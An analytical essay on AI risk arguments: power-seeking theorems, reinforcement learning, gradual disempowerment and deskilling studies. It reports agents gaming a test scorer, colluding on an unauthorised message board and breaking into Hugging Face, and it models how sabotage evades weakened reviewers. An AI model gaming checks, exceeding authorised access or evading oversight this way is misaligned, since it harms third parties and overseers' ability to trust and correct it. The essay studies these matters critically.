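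Longo is right that chance alone doesn't amount to invention. Of the 10^2000 possible answers of 500 words, nearly all are new and nearly all are rubbish. But "average" is the wrong word for what the model learns. For example, the calculation "4,817 × 362 =" probably appears nowhere in the training data, and the average of the answers to other calculations would be useless for completing it. The only reliable way to predict the next tokens is to get the multiplication right. Similarly, a model that could predict the last page of a proof from the earlier pages would have to capture something of how the proof works. Training a model to predict favours whatever skills improve its predictions, although it doesn't guarantee that the model will acquire them.

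Developers also no longer train models by prediction alone. They add *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. In one form, people rate the answers, which probably does push models towards a common taste. In the other, a program checks the result, which is possible when the task is to write working code or a valid proof.

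The second form changes the argument because it can turn an approach that was very improbable, given everything people had written, into the system's usual one. Suppose a model that has only learned to predict text finds a correct proof of some theorem once in a thousand attempts. In 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%, and the checker will recognise it. Training on the successes then makes that kind of reasoning more common. The program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without learning from any human games.

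This suggests the complaint about averages is much stronger for prose than for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the work. No program checks whether an essay is original or a poem is good, so models probably do make prose more uniform, as Alombert fears.

Reinforcement learning also weakens Heylighen's reassurance. He says that a language model chooses steps that are plausible by human standards, so it acquires human values along with human knowledge. Once developers reward results, the system also favours steps that earn the reward, whether or not a person would find them plausible or decent. The training that lets a machine go beyond its human examples therefore also weakens the values it learned from them. Heylighen himself describes *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well by exploiting a loophole instead of doing what its designers wanted.

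### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of the averaging claim because a proof is either valid or not, and Longo makes two definite claims about it. He says that language models can't produce proofs by contradiction, which assume the opposite of a claim and derive an absurdity, because such proofs need longer chains of connections than present programming methods allow. He also says that every new proof requires inventing new concepts and structures.

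In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI (October 2026) released 722 manuscripts by a model it has not yet made public. They include a result about where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, has no zeros. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. We don't have to trust the company or the model for these, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. The others await human checking, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI itself warned they could contain errors. Outsiders also can't run the model to see how often it fails. A correct manuscript can still be unimportant, and mathematicians will take much longer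 to judge which of the 722 matter.

Longo's position is hard to defend even if much of the collection turns out to be wrong or trivial. If a machine has proved something that nobody had proved before, either it invented new concepts or new proofs don't always need them. His claim about proofs by contradiction is also hard to defend, because they are among the most common tools in mathematics and it would be very surprising if hundreds of new papers contained none.

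Longo can limit his claim to the greatest inventions. He mentions the decision to look at the solar system from the sun, the curved spaces of modern physics, and the point at infinity that Renaissance painters used before geometers did. In each case somebody found a new way of seeing a whole field. Proving a list of theorems doesn't show that a machine can do this, and Stiegler's claim that a system can't produce new categories can be defended in the same way. But very few people have done it either, and a definition of thinking that excludes almost everybody doesn't help us decide whether a machine is dangerous.

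A more ordinary limit is the difficulty of finding a good question. Andler and Khamassi distinguish solving a problem from noticing that there is one, and think that researchers have neglected the second. The evidence so far is thin but supports them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Heylighen cites this study to argue that AI does well in closed worlds such as mathematics and much worse in open ones. Two cases can't settle that, and the agents may have failed more because of the current state of the technology than because of a permanent limit.

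The distinction between closed and open worlds is still the most useful one for judging the danger. A proof checker gives a result within seconds, costs little and is never wrong about a step, so a system can learn from millions of failures. Nobody can give a system millions of attempts at deceiving a government or running a company and reliably tell it which ones worked. Skill at mathematics is therefore limited evidence of the skills that Carlsmith lists. Hacking is the worrying exception, because a program can immediately check whether an attack has succeeded.

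## Whether AI systems are agents that seek power

On the pharmacological view, an AI system is part of an industry, and what looks like the machine's purpose is really a company's. This follows from Simondon's criticism of the robot myth and Canguilhem's point about hidden decision-makers, both of which Alombert adopts. If machines have no aims of their own, instrumental convergence does not apply to them, because it concerns agents with final goals.

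Defenders of the thesis can accept much of this. The thesis only requires a system that chooses its actions based on their consequences, which is roughly what companies sell as AI agents. It is harder to say whether power would be useful enough for such a system to pursue.

### Why most goals favour staying on

Suppose a machine can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We don't know what it values, so we treat each of the four outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite. The chance is then three in four that it can reach its favourite only by staying on. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99 in 100.

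Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version for agents that collect rewards as they move between the states of a simple artificial world. Their proof doesn't require every outcome to be equally likely to be the favourite. Any four different values, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest value goes to an outcome that requires staying on. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the possible arrangements, which the larger set of outcomes can't lose.

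"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, measured by how well an agent could do on average over many different goals. If each state's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 0.5, while an agent that can pick the better of two states can expect about 0.67. One of the paper's examples is the video game Pac-Man. If the maze and the ghosts stay the same but a random score replaces the usual one, staying alive will still usually be best, because death leads to a single "game over" state and survival leads to thousands of others.

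The proof has limits, several of which Turner and colleagues state. It covers agents that plan perfectly in finite worlds, and the result about shutdown concerns agents that care about their average reward over the long run. A machine that cared only about the next second would have no reason to keep its options open. Designers also usually try to specify a good reward, so real rewards aren't chosen at random. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that power-seeking agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet understand formally when such agents would disempower anyone else. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory from perfect planners to systems that learn. This addresses part of the problem but doesn't establish which rewards companies will actually use.

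### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- power would help agents with many different goals;
- many agents would therefore pursue power;
- many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's argument depends on the last claim, and evidence for the first doesn't establish it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A machine with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. Small mistakes in its goals wouldn't change this. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't need to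 conquer the world.

Thorstad has three objections to using the theorem to support the last claim. The first is that the theorem supports a different claim, that agents would resist shutdown. An agent could want to stay on to help people or to save the whales.

His second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. In the small example, staying on led to three outcomes. If Dreamland contains ten, the machine's favourite outcome will be in Dreamland ten times in thirteen, and by the same reasoning most machines will go there and stay. So either the danger is easy to remove, or a clever machine will see little difference between the states in Dreamland. But if it values those ten states alike, we shouldn't have counted them separately, and the argument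 that shutdown is unattractive to machines relied on counting outcomes in this way.

This is a good objection to the theorem, but it doesn't apply to a simpler argument. If a machine's task is to build a bridge, every state in Dreamland is equally bad, and so is being switched off, because there is no bridge in any of these cases. Omohundro made this argument about his chess robot, and it doesn't depend on random goals. People who build AI agents give them tasks of this kind all the time.

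Thorstad's third objection is that the arrangements the theorem counts may have nothing to do with any real agent. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values on paper produces a robber, but this doesn't show that he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the arrangements that favour crime without making him more dangerous. A machine that learned its values from reasonable examples may be in the same position. The objection is right, so we can't use the theorem to judge how likely a dangerous machine is unless we know something about its training.

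In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow accepts the assumption of random goals but finds much less instrumental convergence than Bostrom did. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. In any single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve her mind would only delay her.

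Gallow does find that Sia will tend to leave less to chance, to keep the desires she has, and to favour choices that allow more choices later. Suppose that changing her desires would certainly lead to one outcome, while keeping them would let her choose between two others. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times in three. Or suppose she sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will probably wait.

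The last bias is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a desire to survive. Suppose Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Only one plan stops at once and all the others begin by playing, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. The case is artificial, and when somebody reaches for an off switch, surviving usually does leave her more choices later. But it shows that we have to look at the particular situation to predict what she will do. Gallow also points out that one choice can be more likely than another without being likely. Somebody asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

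Other philosophers object to different steps. Southan, Ward and Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, even though goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines what it means to "promote" a goal, which Bostrom's argument takes for granted, and argues that the best-known accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

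### Tarsney's partial defence

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He says an agent has more power when it can bring about a larger range of outcomes, or of gambles between outcomes. If one path offers everything a second path offers and more, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to take the first as the second. To that extent, he thinks, power is a convergent goal.

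But many pairs of paths can't be ranked in this way. Take four possible outcomes and two kinds of power:

| | Power to rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely | Power to raise one outcome to a 1/2 chance, leaving the others at 1/6 each |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that is content with any outcome except one | 100% chance of being content | 83% |
| Agent that is content with only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

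The easily pleased agent prefers the first kind of power and the demanding agent prefers the second, so we can't predict which kind an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no definition of power based on logic alone can avoid this problem.

The problem disappears as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power serves every goal at least as well as any other position, so almost any agent would want it if getting it didn't require giving up too much. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts a good deal about a system with a realistic chance of controlling everything, but little about one with many rivals of similar strength. This partly supports Bostrom's thesis, which he put forward for superintelligences, but makes it depend on a system first getting close to absolute power.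 If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people using AI can keep up with any machine, we can infer little from the thesis about what that machine will do.

Power also doesn't have to come at other people's expense. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person's power limits another's. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an agent can want power without wanting it enough to destroy its rivals. States often seek power, but most don't destroy their neighbours, partly because they care at least a little about the people who live there.

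Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals, and he isn't sure that giving them good goals will be hard. But he points out that if the first superintelligent agent had a 50% chance of seeking power, nobody would need a more exact figure before worrying.

### Where a machine's goals come from

A company chooses what to reward when it trains an AI system, which seems to support the pharmacological critics. But the system may not end up with the goals the company intended, and Thorstad gives examples from simple systems. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked dry to it, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when it was moved to a place with many keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

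People chose the reward in both cases, but not the bucket. The company decides what to reward, the customer sets a task, and training determines what the system does to complete it. The critics who look for human deciders are right about the company and the customer, and MIRI is right about the training. The training is the part that matters for instrumental convergence, because the danger lies in the means a system finds.

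Thorstad thinks such examples are poor evidence about advanced systems, which understand what people want. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. It proposed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research, and it refused for the right reasons.

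MIRI's point that a good answer on an ethics test doesn't show what a system will do also applies here. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, found in its *June–August 2025 progress report* that models cheated on its tests although they knew this wasn't what users intended. So a system can understand an instruction and still not follow it. Thorstad could rightly answer that cheating on a test is very far from infecting humanity with tumours. But if a system knows what we want and does something else, its understanding doesn't give the protection he was relying on, and we need a different reason to think it would stop short of serious harm.

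### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of automatically scored cybersecurity exercises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

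METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents used the board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the cheating.

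The investigators read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted the solutions to particular exercises, or passwords and equipment that the group could share. Many agents wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated, which is why they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Greenblatt says that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, and that typical of the worst cases was an agent that submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

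The agents were reportedly trying to do well in a test, and access to another company's computers was a means to this. None of their reported motives resembles a wish to rule anybody. On Thorstad's scale, the incident is good evidence that agents with a narrow goal will sometimes pursue power, but no evidence that they would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. It also caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

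The agents' behaviour doesn't fit Bostrom's list perfectly either. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn something about the scorer. An agent that valued its own continuation above everything would not have done this, though Bostrom's theory allows an agent to sacrifice itself when that serves its goal better. At least one agent refused to take part. A reader's comment on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes the passage in which it judged the activity malicious. Systems from the same company therefore behaved differently on the same kind of test, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the outcome was inevitable.

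Almost all of the investigation's data came from 7 to 13 July, but OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. METR and Redwood took no payment for the work.

Other companies have had incidents too. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute has recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new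 AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Bad systems or bad companies

There are two ways to explain such incidents. One is that the systems pursued their tasks by means that nobody had asked for. No one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face; they worked out for themselves that it would be useful. The other is that companies set bad incentives and then tested the results carelessly. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so models that were supposed to attack practice targets could reach real ones. At OpenAI, the agent that started the message board had concluded that its exercise couldn't be solved honestly. An unreleased model that the investigators call "highly persistent"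 carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and a company should expect such behavior if it rewards agents for never giving up.

A pharmacological critic would expect the second explanation, and it is partly true. In this case, Canguilhem's hidden decision-makers are the people who trained the agents, decided how long to let them run and failed to notice what the agents were doing. A company may even benefit from headlines about rogue agents, because they make a careless test sound like a natural disaster rather than negligence.

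But the two explanations are compatible. OpenAI is responsible for what happened to Hugging Face under either one, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite whether or not the dog has aims of its own. The explanations matter because they call for different remedies. If the cause was a faulty test, a better test will probably prevent a repetition. If agents trained to complete difficult tasks tend to take whatever helps them, the same thing will happen again outside tests. Researchers quoted by Axios say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

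The available evidence favours the first explanation more than it should, because the investigators had permission to study only the agents and so would find causes in them. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. Another commenter on LessWrong blames OpenAI for these terms and wants the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

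### Chimpanzees and scheming

People have overinterpreted surprising behaviour before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. One of the apes, Nim Chimpsky, learned many signs, but his trainer, the psychologist Herbert Terrace, studied the recordings and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers.

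Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute, so they are insiders who take the subject seriously. They find that researchers in both fields attributed human traits to other agents too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

The paper appeared a year before the attack on Hugging Face, which affects how strong each criticism is. The complaint about anecdotes is weaker now, because about 700 agents took part in the attack and the investigators had some 1,300 transcripts to read. A figure such as 19 actions in 122 runs is also better evidence than a striking story, because it accounts for the runs in which nothing happened. But it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same systems misbehave under other conditions.

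The objection to attributing human traits to AI systems remains serious. The agents wrote about being "poisoned" and about working for a "collective", but they learned to write from people, and people who joined a group of cheats would use similar words. The agents' words may be no better a guide to what caused their behavior than Nim's signs were to his thoughts. Written reasoning is better evidence than a sign because it comes before the action and often predicts it, but it can still be incomplete or wrong.

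Cappelen and the philosopher Josh Dever take the opposite view to Alombert and argue that current language models are full agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. The question about power can be answered without settling this dispute. The harm to Hugging Face would have been just as bad if the agents had no desires. Similarly, Alombert thinks that a machine can deceive people without thinking.

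### Telling the explanations apart

METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate what "motives" led to the worst of them and how training and deployment produced those motives. It would prefer independent researchers to do this or at least review the results. Experiments could also help, because changing the conditions should have different effects depending on which of the two explanations is right.

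| Change | If the set-up was to blame | If training produced a general tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agents exercises that they can solve honestly | They stop cheating | Some still cheat when it is quicker |
| State plainly which systems are off limits | They stay away from them | They enter them anyway when this helps |
| Tell the agents that nobody is scoring them | They lose interest in the scorer | They look for other things to acquire |
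| Leave their access open after they finish | They don't use it | They keep or extend it |
| Let them believe that nobody is watching | Their behaviour stays the same | It gets worse |

The fourth test is the most useful for the argument about takeover because it separates an agent that takes what it needs for a task and then stops, which is a security problem, from one that keeps gathering access after it has finished, which is what Bostrom predicted. The last test is about scheming, since a system that behaves better when it believes people are watching is hiding something from them, whatever goes on inside it.

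Comparing companies would help too, because if systems that different firms trained in different ways all behave like this, one firm's mistake can't explain it. METR's dozens of incidents suggest that this is the case. But the firms use similar methods and compete for the same customers, so a critic of the industry could say they all made the same mistake for the same commercial reasons. If so, the tendency would be general and the industry would be to blame for it.

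An agent might recognise any of these experiments as a test, which is also the weakness of the trials Alombert proposes. Records of ordinary work that the agents produced before anybody planned an experiment are therefore better evidence, and the companies have most of them. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get.

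OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by slowing its development of new models while it improved its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). This fits Carlsmith's prediction that people would notice smaller failures before large ones. The response is less reassuring if companies learn only to prevent the failure they have already seen.

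## Losing control by takeover and losing it by dependence

OpenAI could slow its work after the break-in at Hugging Face because people could read what the agents had written and see what they had done. In the takeover argument, a machine becomes powerful enough that such people can no longer stop it. They can also lose control without being overpowered, according to the pharmacological critique, because they have already handed over the knowledge they would need to see that something was wrong.

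### Seizure and surrender

In a takeover, an AI system with goals its makers did not intend seizes control. It behaves well while they can still correct it, meanwhile gaining access, collecting money or copying itself, and acts openly only when it expects to win. It might prepare for years and then finish the takeover in days. Developers could prevent this by giving the system better goals or limiting its access. If they fail, people may still notice an early attempt and shut the system down.

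In Stiegler's and Alombert's account, the decisive actor is a company that sells an effort-saving service to willing customers. The customers stop practising what the service does for them, and their children may never learn it. Eventually they can't manage without the service, and the company can raise the price, collect their data or change what the system recommends. This could take a few years or a generation. Laws, schools and better tools could interrupt the process at any point, but it is so gradual that no single day would prompt anyone to raise the alarm.

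Losing control by dependence seems easier to reverse than losing it by takeover, because a court can fine a company and a parliament can break it up, but this is true only while somebody outside the company can still do its work, or at least judge it. Otherwise the authorities may be reluctant to act, just as a town is unlikely to close its only hospital over a billing scandal.

### Losing influence without a coup

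Alignment researchers have also described how people could lose control without any machine attacking them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. A government that needs its citizens has to give them something in return.

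If AI can do people's work more cheaply, institutions gradually stop needing people. Firms replace employees because their competitors do, so less of the national income goes to wages, and businesses cater to whoever still has money to spend. The state comes to rely on taxes from AI companies and on automated police and soldiers, so it has less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. Machines write more of what people read, more people turn to them for company, and the ideas that spread best may no longer be ones that are good for people. Each change makes the others easier. A company made rich by automation can pay for lobbying and persuasive media, and the resulting laws and attitudes favour more automation.

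None of this requires an AI system that seeks power. The loss could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, so alignment in the usual sense wouldn't prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent, because people who wanted to reverse it would need the wealth, votes and shared understanding they had lost. They recommend measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening democratic institutions, and studying how to keep whole societies, as well as individual AI systems, aligned with human interests.

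*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their power. The objection is fair against versions that end in social collapse, since a collapsing society would struggle to keep chip factories and power stations running. It is less serious for a version in which the economy grows and most people stop mattering to it.

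Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. In rich democracies they do little paid work, yet they have a great deal of political influence because they vote. So people can stop being economically necessary without becoming powerless. However, pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old and who staff the ministries that pay the pensions. We have no example of a whole population in the pensioners' position.

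Carlsmith's 5% covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power. If gradual disempowerment is possible, its probability is additional to his estimate.

### Being needed and knowing how

Proletarianisation, Stiegler's word for losing knowledge to a machine, resembles gradual disempowerment. In both, each step can be reasonable for the person who takes it, those who refuse lose out to competitors, and a perfectly obedient machine may still do harm. Alombert's example of a chatbot that satisfies its maker's morality while it exploits teenagers would need little change to fit in Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment.

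Losing bargaining power is different from losing knowledge, and a person can suffer either without the other. A translator may still read three languages better than any machine, but if customers accept a cheaper and slightly worse translation, she loses her income and bargaining power while keeping all her knowledge. An official may sign decisions that a system drafted and that he couldn't have reached or explained himself. He has a salary and a title, and the law requires his signature, but he has lost the knowledge that gave the signature its value.

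The accounts also differ about who gains. Alombert thinks a few large companies do, so she wants to regulate and tax them and give people tools they can govern together. Kulveit and colleagues worry that even shareholders and ministers would lose control, as companies and states that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't. If so, taking AI away from its present owners would not be enough, because a state-owned or cooperative system would face the same competition.

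The table sets out the main differences.

| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Proletarianisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | An AI system with unintended goals | Firms and governments under competition | Firms that sell services and people who use them |
| How fast | Possibly very fast at the end | Years or decades | Years or a generation |
| What people lose first | The power to switch it off | Their usefulness to the economy and the state | Skill and judgement |
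| How capable AI must be | Better than people at tasks that bring power | Able to replace most human work | A mechanical loom is enough |
| What could stop it | Better goals, tests, controls, early warnings | Limits on AI's influence, stronger democracy | Teaching, practice, tools that leave room for both |

The row on capability matters for Alombert's charge that the promise of general AI is a myth. Gradual disempowerment does not require machines to rebel, but it does require machines that can do most of what people do, which is close to the general AI whose development she rejects. Proletarianisation does not require such machines, and researchers can look for it now.

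### What the studies of lost skill have found

Alombert's main evidence is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. Alombert takes the phrases "atrophie cérébrale" (brain atrophy) and "dette cognitive" (cognitive debt) from it, and writes that users who lose access to ChatGPT find it very hard to return to normal brain activity.

In the experiment, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered little of what they had written. Some effects persisted when they later wrote without help, but that result depends on the 18 people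 who returned for a final session.

The findings are plausible and worth testing in a better study, but Alombert's conclusion is too strong. A passenger's brain also does less than a driver's, and nobody calls that atrophy. Atrophy is the wasting away of tissue, which scalp electrodes can't detect. In a comment on the preprint, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also question the sample size, the analysis of the brain recordings and the reproducibility of the results, and they find inconsistencies in the reporting.

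Doctors provide a more serious test, because they acquired their skill long before they had AI. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. They measured how often the doctors, working without the AI, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

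The fall in detection may have causes other than lost skill. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so the patients or the season may explain part of the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections, including that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find, and that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become worse at their work.

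A later Norwegian trial, however, found no significant deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It measured how often a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. The six experienced doctors went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. The seven less experienced ones rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell back to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the trial found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group.

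They suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, so they may have got used to waiting for its signal. The Norwegians had stopped using it, and any such habit may have worn off. That would be good news, because it would mean that practice restores the skill. But the trial could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its results are statistically compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase.

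The strongest evidence of a causal effect comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments and randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-5. After a short period, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everybody the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty.

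| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI throughout | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The effect in the first row is inflated. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. The rule and an attention check together removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI became available. The gap in correct answers shrank to six points but remained significant, while the gap in skipping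 could have been due to chance.

Most of the harm in the second experiment was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. This seems to favor Alombert's view that the design of a tool matters more than its presence. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who ask for hints may differ from those who ask for answers.

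All this happened within about 15 minutes, and nobody tested the participants again the next day. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so some may have seen no point in doing by hand what a machine had just done for them. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present the result as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from one short session on fractions. They are more careful when they discuss the study's limits, and call the effect of long-term use an open question.

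The longer studies measure learning more than the loss of an established skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that secondary-school pupils who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse afterwards than pupils who practised without one, and that a version built to act as a tutor largely avoided this harm. *PAUSE* summarises an analysis of 3.2 million exercises on a teaching platform over ten years, which found that after ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI could solve and later remembered less in supervised tests.

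Software developers show a similar pattern. In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, cited by *Brainrot* (2026) and others, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar code library, and those with AI help mastered it less well. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports an experiment with at most 35 people, who wrote code faster with AI but were slower to find the bugs in it later. They generally knew that they understood the generated code less well.

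There is fairly good evidence that AI help can replace the practice through which people learn, but the evidence that it destroys what experts already know is disputed. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, adds that losing a skill is the easiest of these harms to detect, because the doctor's results get worse, and in principle the easiest to repair, because the hospital can restore the practice. A doctor who never learned the skill shows no such decline. Restoring a skill also requires someone who can teach it.

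### When people can no longer check

Dependence could make takeover easier by weakening the judgement of the people who check what AI systems do. A system or a company could then deceive them more easily. Those who believe in superintelligence can therefore use Alombert's claim about dependence as a premise, whether or not she shares their belief.

In an invented example, an AI agent must get five harmful changes past a reviewer who catches each one with a probability of 50%. It gets all five through about 3% of the time. If she catches only 40%, a relative decline about as large as the one in the Polish study, it succeeds nearly 8% of the time. This moderate loss of skill more than doubles the agent's chance of success because the agent has to get past her five times. The calculation assumes that her chance of catching one change doesn't depend on the others, and that skill at spotting sabotage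 in computer code would decline about as much as skill at spotting growths in a colon. Sabotage may be harder to catch than growths, because an agent can try to hide it.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) is closer to the task that matters because it concerns people who use AI to help judge whether claims are true. In one study it describes, AI help immediately improved people's accuracy, but they became no better at judging claims before receiving help, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined over the weeks. If that result holds up, it is worrying for any safety plan that consists of people using AI to check other AI.

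A good reply is that a human with AI often outperforms a human without it. *Brainrot* itself cites a trial with almost 1,000 consultants in which those with AI did better at data-science tasks. Overseers will need such help anyway. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and reading them at one minute each would take a person about 29 working weeks. Few accountants need to be good at long division, and a reviewer's own decline may likewise not matter much if the helping system is reliable.

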